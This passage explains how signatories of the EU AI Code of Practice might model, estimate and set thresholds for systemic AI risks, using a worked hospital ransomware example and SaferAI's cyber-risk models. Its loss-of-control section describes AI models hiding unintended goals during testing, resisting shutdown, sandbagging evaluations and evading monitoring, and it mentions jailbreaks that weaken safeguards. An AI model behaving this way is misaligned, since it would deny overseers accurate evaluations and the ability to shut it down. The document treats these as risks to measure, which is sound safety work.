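Measures 3.1 and 3.2 cover the evidence. Measure 3.1 concerns "model-independent information", which is not tied to one AI model. A signatory might gather it by searching the web and the research literature, studying past incidents, interviewing experts, forecasting technical trends or surveying members of the public. In the hospital example, this work would produce the figure of 200 attempts per year and the three original probabilities.

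Measure 3.2 covers evaluations of the AI model, which would help the company decide whether the takeover probability should rise to 0.3. The Code's examples include benchmarks, simulations, red-teaming (simulated attacks by testers), human uplift studies and "model organisms" (AI models that researchers give a dangerous trait in order to study it). The testing must be at least state of the art, and part of it must be open-ended so that testers might find abilities nobody thought to look for. As a guide, Appendix 3.4 says that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations.

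A company cannot use a test score directly as a probability in its risk model. If the AI model takes control of 60 of 100 practice networks, the company cannot simply replace 0.2 with 0.6, because a real hospital has staff who may notice the intruder, and its network may differ from the practice ones. The Code requires evaluations to have "external validity", which signatories may show by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. Touzet and colleagues state the general rule that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output.

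The scenarios also affect the evaluations, because Appendix 3.2 requires testers to draw out at least as much of the AI model's ability as the attackers in the scenario could. If the scenario involves a gang that can retrain the model, the testers must consider retraining it too. A signatory whose scenarios include only amateurs would have less reason to consider retraining, but it must still use state-of-the-art techniques to draw out the model's abilities.

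Under Commitment 3, this work can be repeated several times. For example, if open-ended testing shows that the AI model also writes very convincing emails to hospital staff, the company should reconsider the probability of a break-in, which it had left at 0.5, and perhaps write another scenario.

### Event trees, fault trees and expert estimates

Engineers have long used diagrams to break an accident into steps. Jackson and colleagues trace the approach to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The study was the first to use event trees and fault trees on a large scale to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

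An event tree starts with a triggering event and works forward through branches where a safeguard either holds or fails. Without the AI model, 100 of the 200 attempted attacks on hospitals fail at the break-in, 80 at the takeover and 14 at the encryption, and 6 succeed. With the model, 100, 70 and 21 fail at the same stages, and 9 succeed. Staff would then have to stop 21 intruders at the encryption stage instead of 14, and a hospital could use this information to plan its defences.

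A fault tree starts with the harm and works backward to its causes. It joins them with AND where the attacker needs all of them, and with OR where any one is enough. Criminals might break into the hospital's network with a stolen password, which works 37.5% of the time, or through a flaw in its software, which works 20% of the time. If they can try both, and the two are independent, their chance of getting in is:

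1 − (1 − 0.375) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.5

If a failed attempt would alert the hospital, the criminals have to choose one. Their best chance of success is then 37.5%, and the number of successful attacks per year without the AI model falls from 6 to 4.5.

A fault tree can also show the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm, which engineers call minimal cut sets. The example has two such sets. One combines a stolen password with a takeover and encryption, and the other combines a software flaw with the same two events. Both include the takeover, so a safeguard that stopped the AI model from helping with takeovers would remove the model's contribution to both.

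Where past data is lacking, modellers ask experts to estimate the probabilities for the diagrams, usually with a structured procedure to limit bias. Murray and colleagues use a modified Delphi survey called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). In each round, every expert gives four figures per question: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies between them.

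The questions link benchmark tasks to steps in the attack. For example, the researchers might ask how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a particular coding task were the hardest its AI model could solve. A model counts as solving a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and runs the whole chain with each set. The resulting range of possible risk levels shows how uncertain the experts are.

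Other researchers have proposed methods that rely less on exact probabilities. Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 framework by Rodriguez and colleagues that focuses on the cost of cyber-attacks. It draws on more than 12,000 real cases of attempted AI use in such attacks, identifies steps that take at least 10% of an attacker's resources, and measures how much cheaper AI makes them. A method by Wisakanto and colleagues systematically examines the AI model's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, and places each resulting risk in a broad band. A signatory could make a reasonable case for any of these methods under Measure 3.3.

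### SaferAI's nine models of cyber-attacks

The most detailed published application to AI is SaferAI's set of nine cyber models from December 2025. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include ransomware, data theft and sabotage of infrastructure. For each, Murray and colleagues estimated four factors:

- the number of attackers;
- the number of attempts each makes per year;
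- the probability that an attempt succeeds;
- the damage per successful attack.

The researchers split the probability of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' behaviour into 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. They first estimated each factor assuming attackers get no useful help from AI, using incident reports and other data from roughly the previous two or three years. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each of these baseline models. To test this review process, the researchers gave one expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the researchers tested only one person.

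The researchers then estimated how AI would change each factor. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine worked on only one risk model, ransomware attacks on small companies, which required up to 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. For the other eight risk models, and therefore for most of the published results, the estimates came from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists.

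The AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. The estimates were even higher, by a wide margin, for a future AI that could solve every task in the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks. AI systems can already solve nearly all the Cybench tasks. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, which suggests that a capability test that measures only whether attacks succeed would miss part of the risk.

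The expected damage fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts predicted that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that the decrease was partly an artefact of the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. This lowered the average even where the simulated experts predicted little real change.

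The ransomware model for small companies allowed a direct comparison between human experts and experts simulated by AI. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiplied along the chain, and the human estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. The human estimates also had problems. Some experts appropriately gave wide ranges when they disagreed with the group, but others remained confident. One estimated that attackers with AI would do three times worse than the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

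The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities and that defenders do not adapt. Both assumptions tend to raise the estimates. A signatory would have to replace them with evidence about its own safeguards and how fast hospitals or companies improve their defences. It would also need better tests for social engineering (tricking someone into giving access), because the researchers found no suitable benchmark for it.

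### Missing scenarios and dependent steps

A risk model's total covers only the scenarios included in it. In the hospital example, suppose that criminals can also attack through a software supplier. They make 40 such attempts a year, with a 10% chance of breaking into the supplier and then a 50% chance of disabling a hospital with a malicious update. This adds 2 successful attacks a year, or 6 if the AI model raises the chance of breaking into the supplier to 30%. The true total then rises from 8 to 15, but a company that considered only direct attacks would report an increase from 6 to 9. It would find only 3 of the 7 extra attacks, even though its figures for direct attacks were correct.

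A company can make the same mistake within a scenario. If the AI model makes ransomware so easy that attempts rise from 200 to 300, 13.5 attacks succeed rather than 9. Criminals may also take control of the network in a way that nobody modelled. Engineers sometimes allow for this with a "leak" term. If unknown routes gave an independent 5% chance of a takeover, the total probability of that step would rise from 20% to 24%, and the number of successful attacks without the AI model from 6 to 7.2. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term is important but set it to zero for simplicity.

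Missing scenarios are a greater problem for AI than for a reactor. Jackson and colleagues explain that classical methods assume engineers can identify most failures in advance, which is a poor fit for a system that people use for almost anything. Choosing scenarios by how common they were in the past also favours familiar attacks. SaferAI's researchers defend this choice for the following 12 months, when they expect novel attacks to be a small part of the total. The Code partly addresses the problem of missing scenarios by requiring open-ended testing and monitoring after release. An overlooked scenario could also lead a signatory to wrongly class a new model as "similarly safe or safer".

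Dependence between steps can distort the result even when the scenario is complete. The calculation for the hospital was valid because each probability assumed success in the previous steps. Suppose instead that experts had given the same three figures as averages over all attackers, and that half of the attempts came from professionals and half from novices:

| | Break-in | Takeover | Encryption | Successes per 100 attempts |
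|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Novices | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | |

Multiplying the averages still gives 6 successful attacks out of 200 attempts, but the correct total is 14.1. The professionals are better at every step, so attackers who get past one barrier are more likely to get past the next.

The effect of the AI model then depends on whom it helps. If it raises only the novices' chance of a takeover, from 0.05 to 0.25, the average rises to 0.3 as before, but successes increase by only 0.4 a year because novices still fail at the other steps. If it raises only the professionals' chance, from 0.35 to 0.55, the average is again 0.3, but successes increase by 8 a year. The simple multiplication would give an increase of 3 in both cases.

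SaferAI's researchers avoid part of this problem by asking experts for the probability of each step given success in the previous one. They also tie the estimates to a specific type of attacker. But they do not model every link between factors. For example, a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers, but their models treat the two separately.

### Loss of control and harmful manipulation

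Murray and colleagues believe their method can extend to all four specified systemic risks, because each has an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. So far they have tested it in depth only on cyber offence. Loss of control and harmful manipulation are harder cases.

For loss of control, a signatory could write a chain in which an AI model acquires a goal its developers did not intend, hides it during testing, gains access to outside computers and resists being shut down. This chain has no historical rate without AI, so there is no baseline like the 6 attacks in the hospital example. A model that is good at deception will also probably do better at hiding its goal, gaining access and resisting shutdown, so multiplying the average probabilities of these steps could greatly underestimate the probability of the whole chain.

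Counting attempts is also difficult because copies of a model may not fail independently. Suppose 1,000 copies are running and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of escaping control. If the copies fail independently, the chance of at least one escape in a year is about 63%. If a single hidden flaw would cause all 1,000 to escape together, the chance of any escape is only 0.1%. The expected number of escapes is one in both cases, so it does not distinguish between these two very different risks.

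A model might also corrupt the evidence by deliberately performing badly in tests, a form of deception that researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues point out that this would make every risk model that relies on the test results too optimistic at once, and that its probability could matter more than any other number in the analysis. Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to minimise the risk of such deception, but they cannot easily show that they have done so.

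Some researchers therefore start from how people keep control rather than from a chain of events. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which describes a system as loops in which a controller acts and receives feedback. The analyst asks how each action could go wrong. An operator might never use an off switch, or might use it for the wrong length of time. An AI model might feed false information to the sensors the operator relies on. This approach can expose weaknesses without an agreed order of events. It does not produce a probability, so the signatory would still have to estimate one, at least in words, under Measure 3.4.

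*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) offers a possible indicator, a score meant to predict loss of control. The researchers scored 13 leading AI models, then tested them in contained scenarios, five in each of four areas, where the models pursued harmful goals and tried to evade monitoring. The score had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. With only 13 models, the standard 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.54 to 0.95. The score could help a signatory rank its models, but the study cannot show how often a failure in a contained test would lead to a disaster outside it, which is the missing part of the risk model.

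Harmful manipulation is difficult to model for a different reason, which is that its effects are often gradual. Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree for an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its branches include highly convincing fake media, human overseers who fail to detect it, and recommendation algorithms that spread it. Each branch is plausible, but there is no agreed measure of whether an election has been destabilised, and people can be partly persuaded.

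Small differences in persuasion can also decide an election. For example, a candidate might lead by 20,000 votes when a campaign of fake videos reaches 5 million of the candidate's supporters. If the videos persuade 0.3% of them to stay at home, the candidate loses 15,000 votes and still wins. If they persuade 0.5%, the candidate loses 25,000 votes and is defeated. A study would need many thousands of participants to tell these two effects apart, and its result might not hold for another country or campaign. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for harm that spreads through society over time, such as disruption to the labour market. Manipulation of a whole population may be closer to that kind of harm than to a ransomware attack.

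The Code's definition of harmful manipulation also covers targeting "high-stakes decision-makers". If a fraudster uses an AI model to impersonate a minister's adviser, the attempts can be counted and the steps are fairly clear, so a signatory could model this scenario much like the attacks on hospitals. This gives signatories a reason to prefer such scenarios to the slower manipulation of millions of people. Measure 2.2 does not specify how much of a risk the scenarios must cover, so the AI Office would have to argue that a set of only the easier cases was not "appropriate".

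## Estimating the probability and severity of harm

After a signatory has modelled how its AI model could lead to harm, Measure 3.4 requires it to estimate the probability and severity of the harm for each systemic risk. In the hospital example, the company worked out that its AI model would add three successful ransomware attacks a year. If an average attack costs €10 million in repairs and lost treatment, the model adds €30 million of damage a year to the €60 million the criminals already cause.

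This result depends on the company's guess that the AI model raises the chance of a takeover from 0.2 to 0.3. Suppose its experts consider anything from 0.22 to 0.40 plausible. The lowest estimate of the added damage per year is then:

200 × 0.5 × (0.22 − 0.20) × 0.3 × €10 million = €6 million

The highest is:

200 × 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.20) × 0.3 × €10 million = €60 million

The upper probability is less than twice the lower one, but it gives ten times the damage, because only the increase over 0.20 counts. If the cost of an attack is also uncertain, say from €5 million to €20 million, the estimated damage ranges from €3 million to €120 million. Both inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes together, so the company could use a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how likely each level of damage is.

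### What Measure 3.4 allows

The signatory's estimation methods must be at least state of the art. They must take account of the signatory's scenarios, risk modelling, model evaluations, monitoring and any serious incidents. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes estimation as the step that combines the findings from the other steps. The estimate then informs the decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

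The rules on format are much looser. The estimate may be a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or anything else that is "adequate", and it may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. Samwald and colleagues give three examples in the measure:

- a score in words, such as "moderate" or "critical";
- a matrix in words, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high";
- a matrix in numbers, with a range of percentages for the probability and a range of euros for the damage.

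Ziosi and colleagues note that risk management standards also accept all three kinds of measure, depending on the context and purpose. The labels vary, however. The Code calls the matrix of percentages and euros "quantitative", but Koessler and colleagues would call it semi-quantitative, because they use that term for ranges such as 1–5% and reserve "quantitative" for exact values.

Measure 3.4 does not require a signatory to define the words it uses in an estimate, state the period the estimate covers, or say whether the estimate is for the total risk or only the part its model adds. It also does not specify when a verbal estimate is adequate, so a signatory could run an advanced simulation and report the outcome as "moderate".

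### One finding in three formats

To fill in the matrix of percentages and euros, the company has to convert its average of three extra attacks into a probability. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one extra attack in a year is about 95%. It falls to 45% if the takeover probability is 0.22 and rises above 99% if it is 0.40. The company could report the finding in any of these ways:

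| Format | The hospital finding | What a reader can check or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Score in words | "Moderate" | Whether the company uses the word consistently, provided it has defined it |
| Matrix in words | "Probability: likely", "impact: high" | Whether the probability or the impact seems wrong |
| Matrix in numbers | A 45% to 99% chance per year of at least €10 million in added damage | The probability, the damage, the period and the width of the range |

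A reader who sees only "moderate" cannot tell whether the company means €6 million of added damage, €60 million of added damage, or the total of €90 million. The word could also describe a 1% chance per year of an attack that costs €3 billion. That risk adds €30 million a year on average, the same as the three smaller attacks, but a government would prepare for it differently.

The matrix in words separates these two cases, because the company would label the €3 billion attack "unlikely" and "critical", but it still gives no range. An expert who puts the probability of takeover at 0.25 and another who puts it at 0.40 could both accept the labels "likely" and "high" without noticing that the second expects four times as much added damage.

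Given the numbers and the risk model used to produce them, a hospital's security staff could argue that 0.40 is too high for their networks. Lowering the upper limit to 0.30 would cut the maximum from €60 million to €30 million. An insurer could compare the €10 million with its own claims.

The company's best guess puts the chance of at least €50 million in added damage at about 18%, but it could be anywhere from less than 0.1% to about 72%. Numerical estimates can also mislead if the company reports the probability for only one level of damage, because its choice of level can make the same risk look almost certain or fairly remote. A full probability distribution, which Measure 3.4 also permits, would avoid this.

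An estimate in euros also leaves out some of the harm, such as the deaths that may occur when a hospital loses its systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, measured severity in ten areas, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. It acknowledges that comparing these areas involves difficult judgements, such as how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression. A signatory can avoid some of these judgements by estimating deaths and financial losses separately. For the effects of manipulation on democracy, a carefully defined verbal rating may be more informative than an invented figure in euros.

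### The objection that numbers give false precision

The main argument against numerical estimates of AI risk has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many of the feared disasters have never happened, so there are no base rates, or past frequencies, to start from.
2. Estimates therefore depend on experts, who disagree widely.
3. Developers can measure how well a model does on tests, but test scores are a poor guide to real harm.
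4. A figure such as €30 million therefore looks much more exact than it is, and decision-makers may trust it too much.

The lack of base rates is most serious for new kinds of harm. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that for the most advanced AI, nobody can list all the relevant events, let alone count them. A long period without a disaster sets an upper limit on its frequency, as Murray and colleagues point out for biological weapons, but the limit is loose. Fifty years without an event, for example, would show with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance was below about 6%, assuming it stayed constant.

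Cybercrime is common, but its baseline is uncertain too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of $500 billion in worldwide damage per year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. The figures differ partly because the larger one covers the whole world and includes spending on defence.

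Expert disagreement can be far wider than the tenfold range in the hospital example. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. They asked for the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

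Biology also provides the clearest evidence that test scores can mislead. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. Virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts.

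The non-profit Active Site then tested whether AI models could help novices in a real laboratory. It randomly divided 153 people into a group with only internet access and a group that could also use AI models, some of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core work, compared with 6.6% of the group with only internet access.

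These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could not rule out that AI doubled the success rate, or halved it. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, and those on sale at the end of 2026 are much more capable. The trial still shows that a company cannot infer from a high test score alone that a model will help novices in practice.

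### How accurate the estimates have been

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. That raises expected deaths from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500.

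Most of the participating experts thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that o3 had reached it by April 2025.

The 77 people whom Parry and colleagues surveyed made the opposite mistake about its practical effect. Before the results of the laboratory trial came out, they predicted how many novices would succeed:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
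|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, whom a company would naturally consult, were the least accurate. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, but a signatory would have good reason to include trained forecasters on its panel.

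The conditional estimate of 1.5% also looks doubtful. When Parry and colleagues ran their first survey, AI had already met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk fivefold, yet the median estimate was still 0.3%. The two panels answered slightly different questions, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a signatory should ask its experts again once a model crosses a threshold rather than rely on their earlier estimates.

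Experts responded to evidence. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after the trial, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved much closer together. However, the experts had also seen each other's forecasts, and a group can converge on a wrong answer. If there is no outbreak in 2028, that will be only weak evidence about which estimates were accurate, because a year without an outbreak is almost as likely if the risk is 1% as if it is 0.005%.

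AI models are not yet a reliable substitute for a panel of human experts. Murray and colleagues found that SaferAI's simulated experts gave lower estimates of the risk than the human experts did. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though they were told in the prompt that it could solve all the easier ones too. Their estimates were similar whichever of two hacking benchmarks the researchers used, which shows that the method is consistent but not that it is accurate.

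### Why use numbers anyway

A company that calls a risk "moderate" relies on the same thin data and the same experts as one that gives a number, so the poor record of numerical estimates is no reason to prefer verbal ratings. False precision comes from reporting a single figure. Measure 3.4 allows ranges, and a company that reports "€6 million to €60 million" shows how uncertain its estimate is.

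Murray and colleagues warn that their ranges reflect uncertainty about the average outcome, not the full spread of outcomes, so the ranges probably understate risks with rare but enormous losses. In the hospital example, losses could average €10 million per attack even with a small chance of an attack that shuts down a hundred hospitals at once. The researchers recommend modelling such extremes separately.

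As Koessler and colleagues argue, a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it states a number. Suppose a safeguard costing €20 million a year would prevent all three extra attacks on hospitals. A company that declines to buy it acts as if the attacks cost less than €20 million, or as if the hospitals' losses mattered less than its own. The company still makes this judgement if it describes the risk in words instead of numbers, though it does not follow that anyone can make it well.

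The strongest reason to quantify risk is that numbers make disagreement and error easier to find. Murray and colleagues published their estimates partly so that other experts could pinpoint where they disagree. They add that a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to disprove, whereas if a predicted tenfold increase did not appear in the yearly figures, that would prompt a review of the model.

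Smaller effects take longer to check. If the AI model raised the average from six successful attacks a year to nine, about one year in five would still have six or fewer. AI models and criminals' methods also change at the same time, which makes it hard to trace a trend to one model. The researchers therefore propose to register their predictions before studies of how much AI helps attackers, so that the results can show whether the predictions were wrong.

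Numerical estimates are easier to justify for some risks than for others. Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected damage from cyber-attacks with a formula much like the hospital calculation, but they present their inputs as illustrative assumptions and do not want the result to determine release decisions. For biological risk, they found too little evidence to support a numerical threshold. Under Measure 3.4, a signatory could reasonably give figures for cyber offence and use defined categories for risks without usable data. It would be harder to justify rating ransomware risk as "moderate" without giving a figure.

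### What the AI Office and the public see

Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report must contain the risk estimates, a justification for them, and any information relevant to understanding the results. The AI Office could therefore argue that a one-word estimate is incomplete without its definition and the reasoning behind it. Signatories may redact the report only where national security law requires it, although small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

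The report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the "fully elicited" model. Elicitation is the technical work of drawing out everything a model can do, for example with better prompts, tools or further training.

Suppose the €30 million estimate is for the fully elicited model, and the company's safeguards stop two thirds of the criminals from using it. The model then adds one attack a year, causing €10 million in damage. If the company is unsure whether the safeguards stop a third of the criminals or nine tenths, the remaining damage is between €3 million and €20 million a year. A report that the risk falls from "high" to "moderate" would not show how well the safeguards work, or how much the result depends on them.

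In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. A signatory could not attribute all of that reduction to its own safeguards, because the screening depends on lawmakers and other companies.

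The public sees much less than the AI Office, which must keep what it receives confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act. When Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish a summary of its Model Report, the summary need only include "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards. The signatory need not publish a summary at all if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. A company could therefore give the AI Office a range of €6 million to €60 million and tell everyone else that the risk is "moderate". Outside experts couldn't dispute the takeover probability because they wouldn't see it.

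## Risk tiers, safety margins and the decision to proceed

Once a signatory has estimated how likely and how severe a harm is, it must decide whether to proceed with the model. Measure 4.1 covers the criteria for that decision, and Measure 4.2 covers what follows from it. The main criteria are risk tiers, which are measurable levels of ability that the signatory defines in its Framework. In the hospital example, the company could set a tier at a score of 75% on a test in which its model tries to take control of practice networks.

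### What a tier must contain

Measure 4.1 requires tiers for each systemic risk, and sets three conditions for them:

- The signatory must define them in terms of the model's capabilities. It may add the model's propensities (tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive), risk estimates or other suitable measures.
- They must be measurable.
- They must include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

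A company therefore cannot define a tier only as "more than €50 million of added damage a year", although it may combine that figure with a test score. Capabilities come first because, as Koessler and colleagues argued, developers can test them more reliably than they can estimate risk.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, contains two measurable tiers for cyber offence. A model reaches the lower tier when it can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, and the higher tier when it can do the same with challenges that would take the expert 40 hours. The template presumes that a model has reached its tier for chemical and biological weapons if the model does about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had already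 strengthened their safeguards as a precaution. For harmful manipulation, the August 2025 version called for a measurable tier but left the definition blank.

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define risk tiers for the four specified systemic risks. For other systemic risks, it allows different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable. A company that identified discrimination as a systemic risk could perhaps judge it by the rate of biased decisions in real use. Harmful manipulation is a specified risk, so the company needs a capability tier for it, such as the share of people whose opinion the model changes in a ten-minute conversation, even though nobody knows what share would endanger an election.

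The requirement for an unreached tier means that a company whose model solves the eight-hour challenges must define a higher tier. It does not limit how much higher, so the next tier could be at 40 hours or 4,000.

A company may also know its test results before it fixes the tier, because the deadline for approving the Framework is two weeks before release. If it moves an existing tier, however, Measure 1.3 requires it to explain how and why in a changelog, which the AI Office will see.

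### Planned safeguards and forecasts

Under Measure 1.1, the Framework must describe at a high level which safeguards the company would need once a model reaches each tier. At METR's lower cyber tier, for example, users must prove their identity before using advanced hacking abilities, and the company monitors for criminal use. At the higher tier, only highly vetted users get access, with usage limits that prevent a sustained attack. The company also restricts its own staff's access and protects the model against theft by state-level attackers. METR warns that these safeguards may not be enough for their tiers.

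The company must also estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must state the assumptions behind it. The company may use forecasts it produced with other providers.

Suppose the hospital company's last three models, released six months apart, scored 30%, 45% and 60% on the takeover test. If the trend continues, the next one will score 75% in six months, so the company has that long to build the safeguards. Such forecasts can predict a date years later than the real one, as the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on virology showed.

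### No rule connects the estimate to the tier

In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues write that a tier "corresponds to a certain level of systemic risk". Measure 4.1 does not require a signatory to calculate that level and put the tier where the risk becomes too high. The signatory must take the results of its risk analysis into account when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, but its risk estimate need not affect where it sets the tier.

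Suppose the company sets its tier at 90%. Its model scores 85%, which is below the tier, and its experts estimate the added damage at €63 million a year. The company notes the estimate and describes the risk as moderate. This estimate doesn't breach any Measure, because the Code lets each signatory decide how much risk is acceptable.

The best counterargument is that Measure 4.1 also requires the signatory to justify how its use of the tiers "ensures" that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It is hard to see how a company could do that without explaining what it considers acceptable and roughly how much risk goes with each tier. The recitals also call for interpreting every Measure in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore object to a Framework that deems a risk acceptable from a test score without giving that explanation.

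The glossary is of little help to the AI Office with this objection, because it does not define "acceptable" and describes acceptance criteria as the criteria signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable. That description is circular unless the signatory adds an outside standard, such as a maximum amount of damage per year.

### Turning a tolerance into a test score

Suppose the company does add one, and decides that its AI model must not cause more than €50 million a year in extra damage from ransomware attacks on hospitals. If p is the criminals' chance of taking control of a network with the model's help, the added damage is:

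200 × 0.5 × (p − 0.20) × 0.3 × €10 million = €300 million × (p − 0.20)

This reaches €50 million when p is about 0.37. The company cannot measure p before release, so it asks experts which test scores go with which values:

| Score on the takeover test | Criminals' chance of a takeover | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.30 | €30 million |
| 75% | 0.37 | €50 million |
| 80% | 0.39 | €57 million |

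The company sets the tier at control of 75% of the practice networks. Its model took control of 60 of the 100, which is below the tier, so the company could release the model if there were no safety margin.

The tier depends on every other number in the formula. If an average attack cost €20 million instead of €10 million, the damage would reach the limit at a takeover chance of 0.28, and the model that scored 60% would already exceed it. A company that writes only "75%" into its Framework hides these assumptions, and may not notice when one of them stops being true.

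### The safety margin

When a signatory applies its criteria, Measure 4.1 requires it to include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must take account of possible limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- the sources of the risk, for instance if the model becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment, for instance if the testers failed to draw out everything the model can do, or if similar assessments were inaccurate in the past;
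- the safeguards, which someone might get around, switch off or subvert.

The Code sets no minimum size for the margin and no method for calculating it. The company might allow 5 percentage points for improvements after release, such as customers connecting the model to better hacking tools, and 10 points for weaknesses in its tests. Together, these allowances lower the line from 75% to 60%. The model has reached that line, so the company must add safeguards before releasing the model.

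Weak testing almost always makes a model look less capable than it is, so adding the two allowances is safer than combining them as if they were random errors, which can partly cancel out. Statisticians often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Here, that method would give a total allowance of about 11 points and a line at 64%, and the model would pass.

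Neither calculation accounts for uncertainty about the takeover chance a score implies. For the model that scored 60%, the experts considered any chance from 0.22 to 0.40 plausible, and at 0.40 the added damage is €60 million. A model that scored 59% would be acceptable under the lowered threshold, even though its worst plausible damage was almost the same. The company could address this by requiring the upper end of the estimate, not just the best guess, to stay below €50 million, which Measure 4.1 permits but doesn't make mandatory.

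Appendix 1.3 also includes factors outside the model, such as the number and motivation of malicious actors, among the sources of risk. If the model made ransomware so easy that attempts rose from 200 to 300 a year, the added damage at a 60% score would be €75 million. To stay within €50 million, the company would have to lower the tier to a score of about 48%, assuming the chance of takeover rises linearly with the score.

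The accuracy of past forecasts is hard to use in setting a safety margin because the errors go in both directions. Experts expected AI to match virologists on a written test later than it did, and then overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. A company could cite the first error to justify a wide margin and the second to justify a narrow one.

The safety margin needs a separate allowance for safeguards becoming less effective. Suppose a later model scores 90%, which corresponds to €70 million in added damage. If its safeguards stop 40% of the criminals, €42 million remains and the company can proceed. If a new jailbreak makes the safeguards half as effective, the damage rises to €56 million. Appendix 3.3 therefore requires signatories to test safeguards more thoroughly the more the acceptance decision depends on them. Signatories must also consider how likely the safeguards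 are to weaken.

### When testers get too little out of a model

Under-elicitation means that testers fail to bring out abilities that a determined user would find. Suppose the testers gave the model one attempt at each practice network. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, a second attempt would raise the score to 84%, and a 15-point margin would not cover that 24-point increase. The real increase would probably be smaller, because a model that fails on a network once is likely to fail on it again, and a real hospital might notice the first failed attempt.

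The margin can also fail for a model with a lower score. A model that scored 55% in the company's tests but 80% when used by a well-equipped gang would fall below the 60% line and still exceed the €50 million tolerance.

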